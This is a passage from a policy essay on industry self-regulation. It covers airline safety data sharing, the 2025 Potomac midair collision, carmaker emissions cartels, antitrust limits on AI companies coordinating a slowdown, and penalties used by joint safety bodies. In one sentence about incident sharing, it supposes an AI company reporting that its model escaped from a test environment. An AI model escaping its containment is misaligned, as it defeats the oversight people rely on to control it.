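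Even accident investigators have limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to particular airline accidents. The ASIAS board must approve each request, and again before the NTSB publishes anything it receives. These terms probably persuade more airlines to contribute, but they also make it hard for outsiders to check whether anyone has acted on a warning.

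### How much safer, and why

Supporters of CAST usually say that it nearly met or exceeded its target. But the published figures differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Claimed fall | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 73% by 2007 | Estimated share of past risk that CAST's projects removed | AeroSafety World |
| 74% | Airlines' fatal accident rate | Flying |
| 83% by 2008 | Risk of death or of a fatal accident, compared with a decade earlier | NASA, NHTSA |

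The first figure, 73%, is the weakest evidence. It comes from the experts' own scores, so it could have been just as high even if aircraft had kept crashing as often as before. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, wrote the article that reports it. NASA gave the 83% figure when CAST won the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, and the FAA credits CAST with the entire decrease.

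The official target also used a high baseline, the average for 1994 to 1996, which included both of the 1996 crashes. Of the 1,756 airline deaths between 1988 and 1997, nearly half came in the 30 months that alarmed the commission. A return to the ten-year average would have cut annual deaths by almost half with no improvement in safety.

The number of fatal accidents is less misleading. GAO's figures show an average of six a year in the baseline period and 8.5 a year over the decade, so by this measure the baseline was not unusually bad. Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* reports a 74% fall in the rate. At six accidents a year, airlines would expect 18 in three years, and a 74% cut would leave about five. If the risk had not changed, five or fewer would occur in less than one in a thousand three-year periods, so flying almost certainly became safer.

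The rate for large airlines had dropped from 26 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 to one or fewer after jets arrived in the 1960s, but according to GAO it then stayed fairly steady for three decades. The new decline, which began around the time CAST did, was therefore not just the continuation of an old trend.

But much else changed in those years. Airlines replaced old aircraft with new ones that had better instruments and more reliable systems. Some of CAST's projects concerned the design of new aircraft, and manufacturers might have made those improvements anyway. The FAA also made important fixes mandatory. CAST's first targets did not include cargo fires or fuel tank explosions, the causes of the two crashes that led to its creation. The FAA dealt with both mainly through regulation, requiring fire detection and suppression in cargo holds after ValuJet and less flammable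 fuel tanks after TWA 800.

Every large airline took part, so there is no group of non-members to compare. The nearest substitute is private flying, where the FAA and pilots' groups set up a sister committee with similar methods. Fatal accidents in private flying fell from 366 in 2003 to 313 in 2007, according to the White House, but Flying magazine reports no significant improvement in the rate. Private flying differs from airline flying in many ways, so this doesn't prove that CAST's method failed there. But it suggests that a good list of fixes achieves little without organisations that can carry them out, as an airline can by retraining all its pilots and re-equipping its fleet. The private-flying committee can only send advice to thousands of amateurs.

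CAST probably contributed substantially to the airlines' improvement, since it helped a divided industry agree on what to do first. Nobody has separated its effect from those of new aircraft and new rules.

In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, and Congress responded with a law requiring more experience and better rest for pilots. After the crash, US airlines went almost 16 years without another major passenger crash, though one passenger died in an accident in 2018 and another in 2019. *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety*, published by ALPA, the largest pilots' union, attributes the improvement mainly to pilots and airlines, but the law passed after Buffalo is a reason to doubt that they did it alone.

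### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

The helicopter's route passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the river's east bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and keep clear. On the night of the collision, the helicopter was also flying too high.

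Airliners have equipment that alerts pilots to nearby aircraft and, if the danger increases, tells them to climb or descend. The NTSB collected records of these instructions, along with other records of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. Some of the records overlap.

| Type of record | Close calls near the airport | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' confidential reports | 85 reports, 2020–24 | Airlines, ASIAS |
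| Controllers' confidential reports | 26 reports, 2011–23 | FAA air traffic service, ASIAS |
| NASA's reporting system | 33 reports, 1988–2024 | Public |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 78 instructions to avoid a helicopter, 2021–24 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| FAA collision-risk software | 15,214 passes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, 2021–24 | FAA air traffic service, ASIAS |
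| FAA flight-path records | 348 passes within 500 feet, 2018–25 | FAA air traffic service |
| Army near-miss reports | None, 2019–25 | Army |

Most of the 15,214 passes were probably not emergencies, because aircraft may fly that close when one pilot has the other aircraft in sight. But in 85, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. ASIAS supplied these counts after the collision. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that ASIAS had access to the data before the collision but did not actively monitor them.

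ASIAS did monitor the instructions to climb or descend, and had identified some risk near two bridges farther along the river. But the equipment does not give these instructions to a landing aircraft below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. The earlier alerts continue at lower heights, but about half the airliners at the airport did not record them. By the measure ASIAS used, the airport looked better than the national average, with 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7.

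Those who favour sharing can fairly say that too little was shared. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, although the Department of Defense belonged to CAST. The Army also did not collect flight data that would have shown how often its helicopters flew too high. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet for American, belonged to ASIAS but could not see the FAA's records of close passes. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered an airliner's warning. When one found out, it changed its procedures, as the theory predicts.

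But controllers at the airport had already reported the danger. After a near collision in almost the same place in 2013, they proposed moving or abolishing the route, and they made further proposals in later years. The FAA did not adopt them. It also refused to mark the danger spots on pilots' charts, saying such markings were for hazards on runways and taxiways. Its collision-risk software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the encounters as a near collision.

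NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to review data and act on recommendations in the probable cause, and lists poor data sharing only as a contributing factor. That ranking seems right. More sharing might have alerted the Army or PSA, but the FAA already had enough information to move the route, and no other body could make it do so. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, points out that the FAA requires airlines to share information about hazards with outsiders but had not asked the same of its own air traffic service.

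Protection from blame was also weaker in practice than in principle. Controllers at the airport told investigators they felt comfortable filing confidential reports. But Homendy reported that some staff elsewhere in the air traffic service feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and that one specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired.

The FAA removed the dangerous part of the route from its charts in March 2025. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in a close call, and create a public database of close encounters and their locations. The database would let outsiders notice an ignored danger without publicly naming violators.

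### Why sharing came easily to airlines

Airlines compete on fares, routes and timetables, but rarely on their crash rates. An airline loses no customers by telling a rival how to avoid a mountain, and it benefits if the rival's safety keeps the public willing to fly. A company would have more to lose by sharing if its safety methods were also commercial secrets.

Airlines can also learn easily from one another because they fly the same few types of aircraft to the same airports. A warning system that works for one airline will usually work for another. Chemical companies have less to copy from one another because their plants and processes differ. Airline crashes are also unmistakable, and independent investigators publish the causes.

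Finally, the FAA licenses every airline. Confidential reporting protects a pilot who admits an honest mistake, but the FAA can still ground an unsafe airline. Five weeks after the ValuJet crash, the FAA pressed the company into halting all its flights, which did not resume until late September. Because the FAA had this power, airlines could share safety data without having to threaten one another. The Army needed no such licence to fly along the Potomac, and before the collision it neither joined ASIAS nor asked the FAA for its data.

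## Joint bodies that delay safety or shut out competitors: the carmakers' cases

An airline loses nothing by helping a rival avoid flying into a mountain, but carmakers stood to lose from one another's progress on clean exhaust. The equipment costs money, buyers get little of the benefit, and once one company fits it, regulators can see that the others could too. So carmakers all had an interest in nobody going first. Sceptics think joint bodies tend to serve interests like this one, whatever their founders intended. Competition authorities have twice accused carmakers of acting together on this interest.

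### The smog case of 1969

By the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit had shown that sunlight turns car exhaust into Los Angeles smog. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a county official, asked the carmakers what they were doing about it, and Ford replied that the vapours dispersed too quickly to be a problem. The companies then began joint research through the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents without charging one another royalties.

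A pool like this can speed up progress, because no company can keep a good device from the rest, but it also reduces the reward for inventing one. Few drivers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust, so an inventor's best hope of profit was to sell the device to rivals once the law required it. Members of the pool had given up that income.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association and the four main carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing or installing pollution controls, agreeing to introduce equipment only on a common date and to limit publicity about their research.

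The department described three delays. The first involved a device that returns leaking gases from the crankcase to the engine, which dealt with roughly a quarter of a car's hydrocarbon emissions. The companies fitted it to 1961 models in California but allegedly agreed to keep it off cars elsewhere until the 1963 models, although some were willing to install it a year sooner. They allegedly delayed an improved version in 1962 and 1963. In 1964, they allegedly agreed to postpone exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models.

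California's law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved two devices. In June 1964 the state approved four, all from companies outside the car industry. Within about two months the carmakers announced that they could fit their own systems to 1966 models after all. This suggests that they could have moved faster than they had admitted, but not that they had agreed to hold back, since each company had its own reasons to ask for more time.

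No court ever decided whether the carmakers had conspired. The companies settled in September 1969, and a judge approved the terms in October. They admitted nothing and paid no fine, but promised to license the pooled patents free to anyone who asked and not to restrain competition over pollution controls. Cities and members of Congress had wanted a trial to bring out the evidence. Because the settlement came before any testimony, others suing the carmakers could not use it as proof of a conspiracy.

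### The German carmakers and their fluid tanks

The European case ended in a formal finding, and the companies admitted their part. It concerned a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Up to a point, using more fluid makes the exhaust cleaner, but the car then needs either a larger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills. If a carmaker wants a 16-litre tank to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use only one litre per 1,000 kilometres, even if two would clean the exhaust much better.

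In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had colluded between 2009 and 2014 over the fluid used to clean diesel exhaust. They had agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged estimates of average consumption. Each company could therefore be confident that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

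The carmakers had reached these agreements through regular technical meetings, some of which were useful and legal. The Commission told them they could develop dosing software together, discuss the fluid's quality and standardise the opening through which drivers add it. It also dropped an accusation about petrol cars' particle filters for lack of evidence. It had never before punished companies for colluding only on technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%.

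The Commission did not find that the companies had agreed to cheat in emissions tests, the practice that Volkswagen admitted in 2015. It also did not measure how much extra pollution the cartel caused, because such agreements break European law even without proof of their effects.

Detergent makers similarly went from useful cooperation to collusion. In the early 2000s they worked through their trade association to make washing powder more concentrated, which saves packaging and transport. Some of them also agreed to keep the change from affecting their prices or market shares. In 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million in total, while Henkel escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

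These cases are a biased sample, because competition authorities investigate suspected cartels and have no reason to investigate a joint body that works. But the cases show that a legitimate technical programme can give rivals an opportunity to suppress a better product. Outsiders may find the suppression hard to notice when every car on sale passes the legal test.

### Doing just enough to avoid a law

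The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett offered a theory of such behaviour in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Firms know that the public can campaign for a law, but a campaign takes money and effort, so firms improve just enough that campaigning isn't worth the trouble.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public, and winning it would cost campaigners 30. If firms voluntarily provide an improvement worth 70, the law would add only another 30, which just covers the campaigners' costs, so they would gain nothing by campaigning. If a campaign would cost 80, firms need to offer only 20. Firms therefore have to do more voluntarily when it is easier for the public to organise.

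The public does not necessarily lose when firms forestall a law in this way. In the example, a successful campaign would leave people with 100 minus 30, or 70, the same as the firms offer. If the firms offer 75 to be safe, the public is better off. The firms gain too, because they avoid the stricter law and the cost of fighting it.

Maxwell and his co-authors tested the theory by comparing toxic releases across American states. They found that releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as the theory predicts. But those states may also have stricter inspectors or cleaner industries, and the comparison cannot show that the voluntary cuts prevented any laws.

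The carmakers' behaviour in 1961 fits the theory quite well. The federal health secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, warned that he would ask for a law unless they fitted crankcase devices nationwide, and they promised to do so on their 1963 models. But the public avoids being worse off only if it knows what firms could do and can check that they keep their promises. If the carmakers hid that they could act a year earlier, they may have persuaded people to accept too little. The best evidence of what firms could do is a competitor that does better, and the German cartel removed that evidence.

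### Shutting out smaller rivals

Joint standards can also protect established firms from newcomers. A $5 million test would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The large company might support the test even if it prevented no accidents, because it could drive the small one out of business.

Sometimes firms exclude competitors deliberately. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, learned that an influential fire-safety code might be changed to allow cheaper plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which lost by 394 to 390. The steel makers said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and some of them may have believed it. In 1988, in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, the Supreme Court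 upheld a verdict that one of the steel makers had broken antitrust law.

Some critics see the same motive in AI. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The dispute mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that they are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot withdraw or update them after release. His argument may be sound, but rules based on it would also burden Anthropic's competitors. A joint body can reduce the cost to small firms by charging fees in proportion to size, as the nuclear operators' institute does, and by requiring expensive tests only for the most capable models.

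### What competition law allows

American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

Safety does not fit easily into that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public, so firms cannot defend an agreement on that ground. An agreement that makes products safer can still pass if it also helps competition, for example by giving buyers reliable information.

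European law forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". It makes an exception if an agreement brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 2000 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by manufacturers to stop selling the least efficient washing machines. That agreement set a minimum standard that each manufacturer was free to exceed, whereas the German carmakers had in effect agreed on a maximum.

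Standards are usually legal in both the United States and the EU if any affected company can take part, the procedure is open and nobody has to adopt the standard. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also offer some protection for sustainability standards, provided members remain free to exceed them. Exchanging information is legally riskier when it reveals future prices, products or plans, and less risky when the information is old or an independent organisation combines it, as MITRE does with the airlines' data.

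### What AI companies would risk

An agreement between AI companies to run the same safety tests would carry fairly little antitrust risk if they published the tests and each company decided for itself what to release. The risk would grow if they promised not to test more thoroughly than one another, or if they persuaded cloud providers to refuse service to any developer that had not passed the tests.

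Sharing incident reports should also be legal in most cases. One company could tell another that its model had escaped from a test environment, and how. Disclosing when the model's successor would go on sale would be harder to defend legally. In practice, lawyers may discourage even sharing incident reports, because they cannot review every message between engineers.

An agreement to slow development carries by far the most legal risk. Because it limits what companies will produce, a court might condemn it without hearing the safety argument. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that safety arguments do poorly even under the rule of reason. In Europe, the companies would have to show that slowing down together was necessary and still left them enough to compete over. They could try to present the agreement as a minimum safety standard, like the washing-machine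 makers' minimum efficiency standard, but it would also cap capability.

The question has already reached an American court. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.

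The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is not clearly a promise to act. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption. The carmakers' history only partly supports their argument that competition encourages responsibility. Outside competitors pushed the carmakers to act in 1964, but only because California had passed a law that created a market for the competitors' devices.

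### Whether the companies need an exemption

OpenAI says companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

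The experience of the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of large AI developers that includes OpenAI, supports Amodei. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's outputs, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This shows that the companies' lawyers are nervous, but not that the law forbids these discussions. Just Security, which supports an exemption, acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

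Others oppose an exemption because they distrust the companies. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. If the report is right, some companies do not share OpenAI's confidence in existing law.

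Many antitrust specialists take a position between these two. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of them whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most rejected a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

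Official guidance has been scarce. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and by July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still pursue unlawful collaboration, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports. A company can ask either agency for its opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

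Guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the one filed in September, in which plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. The same problem arose with cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption the next year.

A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026, with two members of the House, would do something similar for AI. It covers serious dangers such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control and theft of models by China. Companies could share information about these dangers and agree to delay a model, provided they notified the Justice Department first. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the danger. The department could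 still ask a court to stop them. Members of an institute that advised the bill's sponsors argue in Just Security that abuse is very unlikely under these conditions.

The requirement to act only for safety may be hard to meet, because a delay that makes a model safer can also save its developer money or protect its older products. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Claims Journal called the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 slim.

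### Open doors, published rules and officials in the room

Supporters of cooperation reply that the carmakers' cases show why a joint body must be designed well. They would let any developer join, publish the rules and have government officials observe the meetings. Even some critics of an exemption accept that the companies should talk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks.

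Published rules would probably have helped most in the German case. If the carmakers had announced that they were limiting the size of their AdBlue tanks, regulators and customers would have asked why. But the companies could still have published a harmless standard and secretly made a separate agreement, so publication works best when outsiders can also compare the products.

Open membership protects small firms from exclusion, which matters in AI because the Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. But open membership allowed the steel companies to fill a meeting with their own supporters. A joint body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also need voting rules that prevent one group of companies from controlling the result.

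Government observers help only if they understand what they hear. Hahn wrote to the carmakers for years but had no way to test their claims about what was technically possible. California learned more by inviting outside companies to submit devices. An official's presence does not make an illegal agreement legal unless a statute protects the agreement. The Defense Production Act protects some government-sponsored agreements, with officials present at the meetings. The federal disaster agency used it in 2020 so that competing companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

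## Which penalties make members improve

Rees thought that embarrassment in front of other chief executives could make a careless member of a joint body spend money on safety. King and Lenox doubt it, because the chemical industry's Responsible Care program relied on embarrassment and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. They think a member will improve only if it stands to lose something it values.

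### From embarrassment to a ban

The table lists penalties roughly from weakest to strongest. The last two rows include FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | How often | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment before peers | INPO, at its yearly meeting of chief executives | Every year | Peach Bottom's managers resisted for more than two years |
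| Higher insurance premiums | The nuclear operators' joint insurer | Routinely | Nobody has measured the separate effect |
| Expulsion from a voluntary association | Chemical distributors' association | At least 12 companies by 2000 | Unknown |
| Lost orders | Clothing brands | The Alliance suspended 179 factories | Factories obeyed cheap rules, but made costly repairs slowly |
| Fines | FINRA | Tens of millions of dollars in a typical year | Many offenders kept working |
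| A ban or shutdown | FINRA, or a regulator such as the NRC | Hundreds of brokers a year, but few nuclear plants | Peach Bottom replaced its managers |

The order is only rough, because expulsion hurts a company only if it needs to be a member. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the American Chemistry Council put more pressure on slow members from 1996. The council gave their names to a committee of its board, whose members contacted them and urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the list, but a company that disliked its position could leave and still make chemicals.

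Chemical distributors, which buy from the manufacturers and sell to smaller customers, had more to fear from expulsion. In 1992 their association suspended several companies that had missed the self-assessment deadline, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. It expelled nine more for refusing the on-site audits that it made compulsory in 1998.

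The distributors' suppliers, not their customers, demanded these audits, because Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products. Nash cites a study of 16 manufacturers, which found that all had become stricter with their distributors and a handful had stopped using some of them. A group of 18 manufacturers also paid for tougher inspections, in which an inspector might watch workers unload chemicals from trucks instead of just reading the written procedure. Manufacturers disciplined their distributors even though the manufacturers' own association had never expelled a member.

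All 12 expelled distributors had refused to be checked. Nash reports no expulsions for a spill or an unsafe warehouse. By April 2000 the auditors had visited more than 120 companies and told three to fix their management systems and pay for another audit. The association kept the expelled companies' names secret. Nash knew of no study of whether the remaining members had become safer.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that mild and severe penalties work best together. In their scheme, a regulator starts with advice and, if a company keeps resisting, moves on to warnings, fines and finally the loss of its licence. Companies take the advice seriously because they know harsher penalties may follow. A regulator that can only close a plant has less influence, because managers know it will hesitate to do that over a minor fault. On this view, INPO's private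 criticism worked as well as it did partly because the NRC could close a plant.

A small fine may be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six and stayed high after the fine ended, perhaps because parents had come to see lateness as something they could pay for. Companies may not behave like parents, but a company can also choose to pay a fine if it is smaller than the cost of a repair.

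### Four trade associations compared

In their 2003 study, *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested whether the power to expel members affects who joins. They studied more than 4,000 American companies and four programmes: Responsible Care, the chemical distributors' programme, and similar ones for forestry and textiles. The forestry and distributors' associations could expel members that neglected their programmes. The textile association let its members choose whether to take part, and about a third did.

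*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises results showing that dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. Only the programmes with a history of expelling members avoided attracting polluters, as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

Lenox presents the role of expulsion as speculation, and four programmes are too few to establish it. If two of the four expelled members and the same two attracted cleaner companies, that match would occur by chance one time in six. The industries also differed in other ways. Participating textile companies tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes, so they had a reason to join regardless of the penalties.

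The study is also about who joins, not whether members improve. A scheme that keeps out polluters has cleaner members from the first day, even if no plant changes anything. Customers can then learn more from a firm's membership, but people who live beside a plant whose owner stayed out are no better off.

### Promises made to a regulator

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied many more cases in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had promised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they would police themselves. Under an EPA policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid much of the usual fine. Short and Toffel asked which of the plants that made the promise went on to comply better with the law.

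Companies were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance.

Companies did better when they had made the promise freely, which suggests that managers' own sense of duty matters, as Rees's admirers believe. But the promise mattered most where inspectors were likely to notice a lapse, which gives some support to those who favour sanctions. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

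The finding about threats is harder to interpret. Threats may make managers resentful, so they do the minimum. But the EPA presumably threatened companies it already suspected, and a company that reports a violation only when threatened may never have intended to change. Short and Toffel could adjust for a plant's past record but not for its managers' intentions. The companies had also made their promises to a government agency rather than to their rivals, so the study does not show how well a joint body can monitor its members.

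### The Center for Offshore Safety

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and released almost five million barrels of oil. The presidential Oil Spill Commission urged the oil industry to create a body like INPO, independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes the industry's technical standards but is also its main lobby.

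The API and other industry groups instead set up the Center for Offshore Safety within the API. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, again asked for an independent body that did no lobbying, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). The Academies suggested separating the Center from the API and requiring every company that worked offshore to join, as WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further* reports. The requirement would have covered about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors working in the Gulf.

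The Center publishes guidance, collects members' incident data and circulates lessons from accidents. It also accredits the companies that audit offshore operators. The government requires these audits. Before 2010, an API standard for managing safety was voluntary and some operators ignored it. The government made it compulsory in October 2010, and since June 2015 has required operators to use accredited auditors. Operators must have a new audit every three years and send the regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), a plan to correct any problems the auditors find.

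Every company still operating had sent in an audit by mid-2017, something the voluntary standard had never achieved. But BSEE (2024) found that the audits had not led to steady improvement. The table shows the average number of deficiencies per audit. Small discrepancies in the totals are due to rounding.

| Deficiencies per audit | 2014–17 | 2017–20 | 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five areas with the most problems | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
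| Twelve other areas | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| All areas | 9.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 |

Companies improved in twelve areas, including training and record-keeping, but made no lasting progress in the five that matter most for preventing accidents, such as analysing hazards and maintaining critical equipment. The regulator, BSEE, calls this "stalled progress". Many companies responded to a deficiency by correcting a document or restocking protective equipment, without dealing with the cause. BSEE can punish a company for failing to correct a deficiency, and in 2024 its staff proposed warning executives that superficial repairs might count as failing to correct it.

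The audits also missed much of the most dangerous work. Auditors must visit 15% of an operator's facilities, and the operator can influence which ones. Of the 48 drilling rigs and similar vessels working in early 2023, 24 had never been audited. Operators argued that a newly hired rig had too few records to examine, and that a rig about to leave was not worth auditing. The Deepwater Horizon was a hired rig. The regulator can directly require a safety management system from an operator but not from the contractors who do at least 80% of the work, according to the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023).

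The Center's own data come from its members' reports. Its most serious class of incident includes deaths, large spills and loss of well control. According to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), members reported 4 such incidents in 2019, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. The rate per 200,000 hours worked rose from about 0.02 to 0.08 and then fell to 0.04. With so few incidents, chance could account for much of this, and the National Academies think the latest changes had more to do with ordinary injuries than with the risk of a disaster.

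Members' reports also included only 3 of the 12 deaths in workplace accidents between 2020 and 2024, according to a comparison with government records by Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former federal offshore regulator. Five of the nine missing deaths occurred in 2022 at facilities run by companies that did not belong to the Center. At least one other occurred during work for a member. The 2022 deaths are weak evidence that members are safer than non-members, even though members accounted for 78% of offshore activity in 2024, because four of the five deaths occurred in one helicopter crash.

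The blog credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety management and spreading good practice, but argues that an independent organisation should collect the data, reporting should be compulsory, and the responsible companies should be named. Compulsory reporting would not be enough on its own. Operators must already report failures of the valves that shut off a well in an emergency, yet government statisticians estimated that more than 41% of these failures went unreported in 2020.

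Nobody knows whether the Center has made another blowout less likely. The United States has not had another disaster like Deepwater Horizon, but about 20 years also passed between the last major offshore disaster of the 1980s and the next one, in 2009. Companies lost control of nine wells in 2013, none in 2017 and four in 2021, when the rate per hour worked was almost twice that of 2013. The National Academies believe the reforms since 2010 have together reduced the risk, but the Center was only one of them. The others included a new regulator, stricter rules for wells, better training and new companies that can cap a leaking well in deep water.

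### FINRA and the brokers who come back

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, has much stronger powers than the Center. It protects investors' money rather than their lives, but there is a plan to model an AI standards body on it. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. A firm generally has to belong to FINRA to deal in securities with the American public, so it cannot resign to avoid a penalty and stay in that business.

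FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also ban individual brokers from working for any member firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and inspects its work. A broker or firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

In 2016, FINRA expelled 24 firms and banned more than 500 people, which was still fewer than one broker in 1,000. In 2019, it expelled six firms and banned about 350 people. The fall could mean that brokers behaved better or that FINRA became more lenient, and these totals can't show which.

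*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, uses public records of every American financial adviser registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which included penalties from regulators, dismissals after an allegation and customer complaints that ended in a payment. At some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

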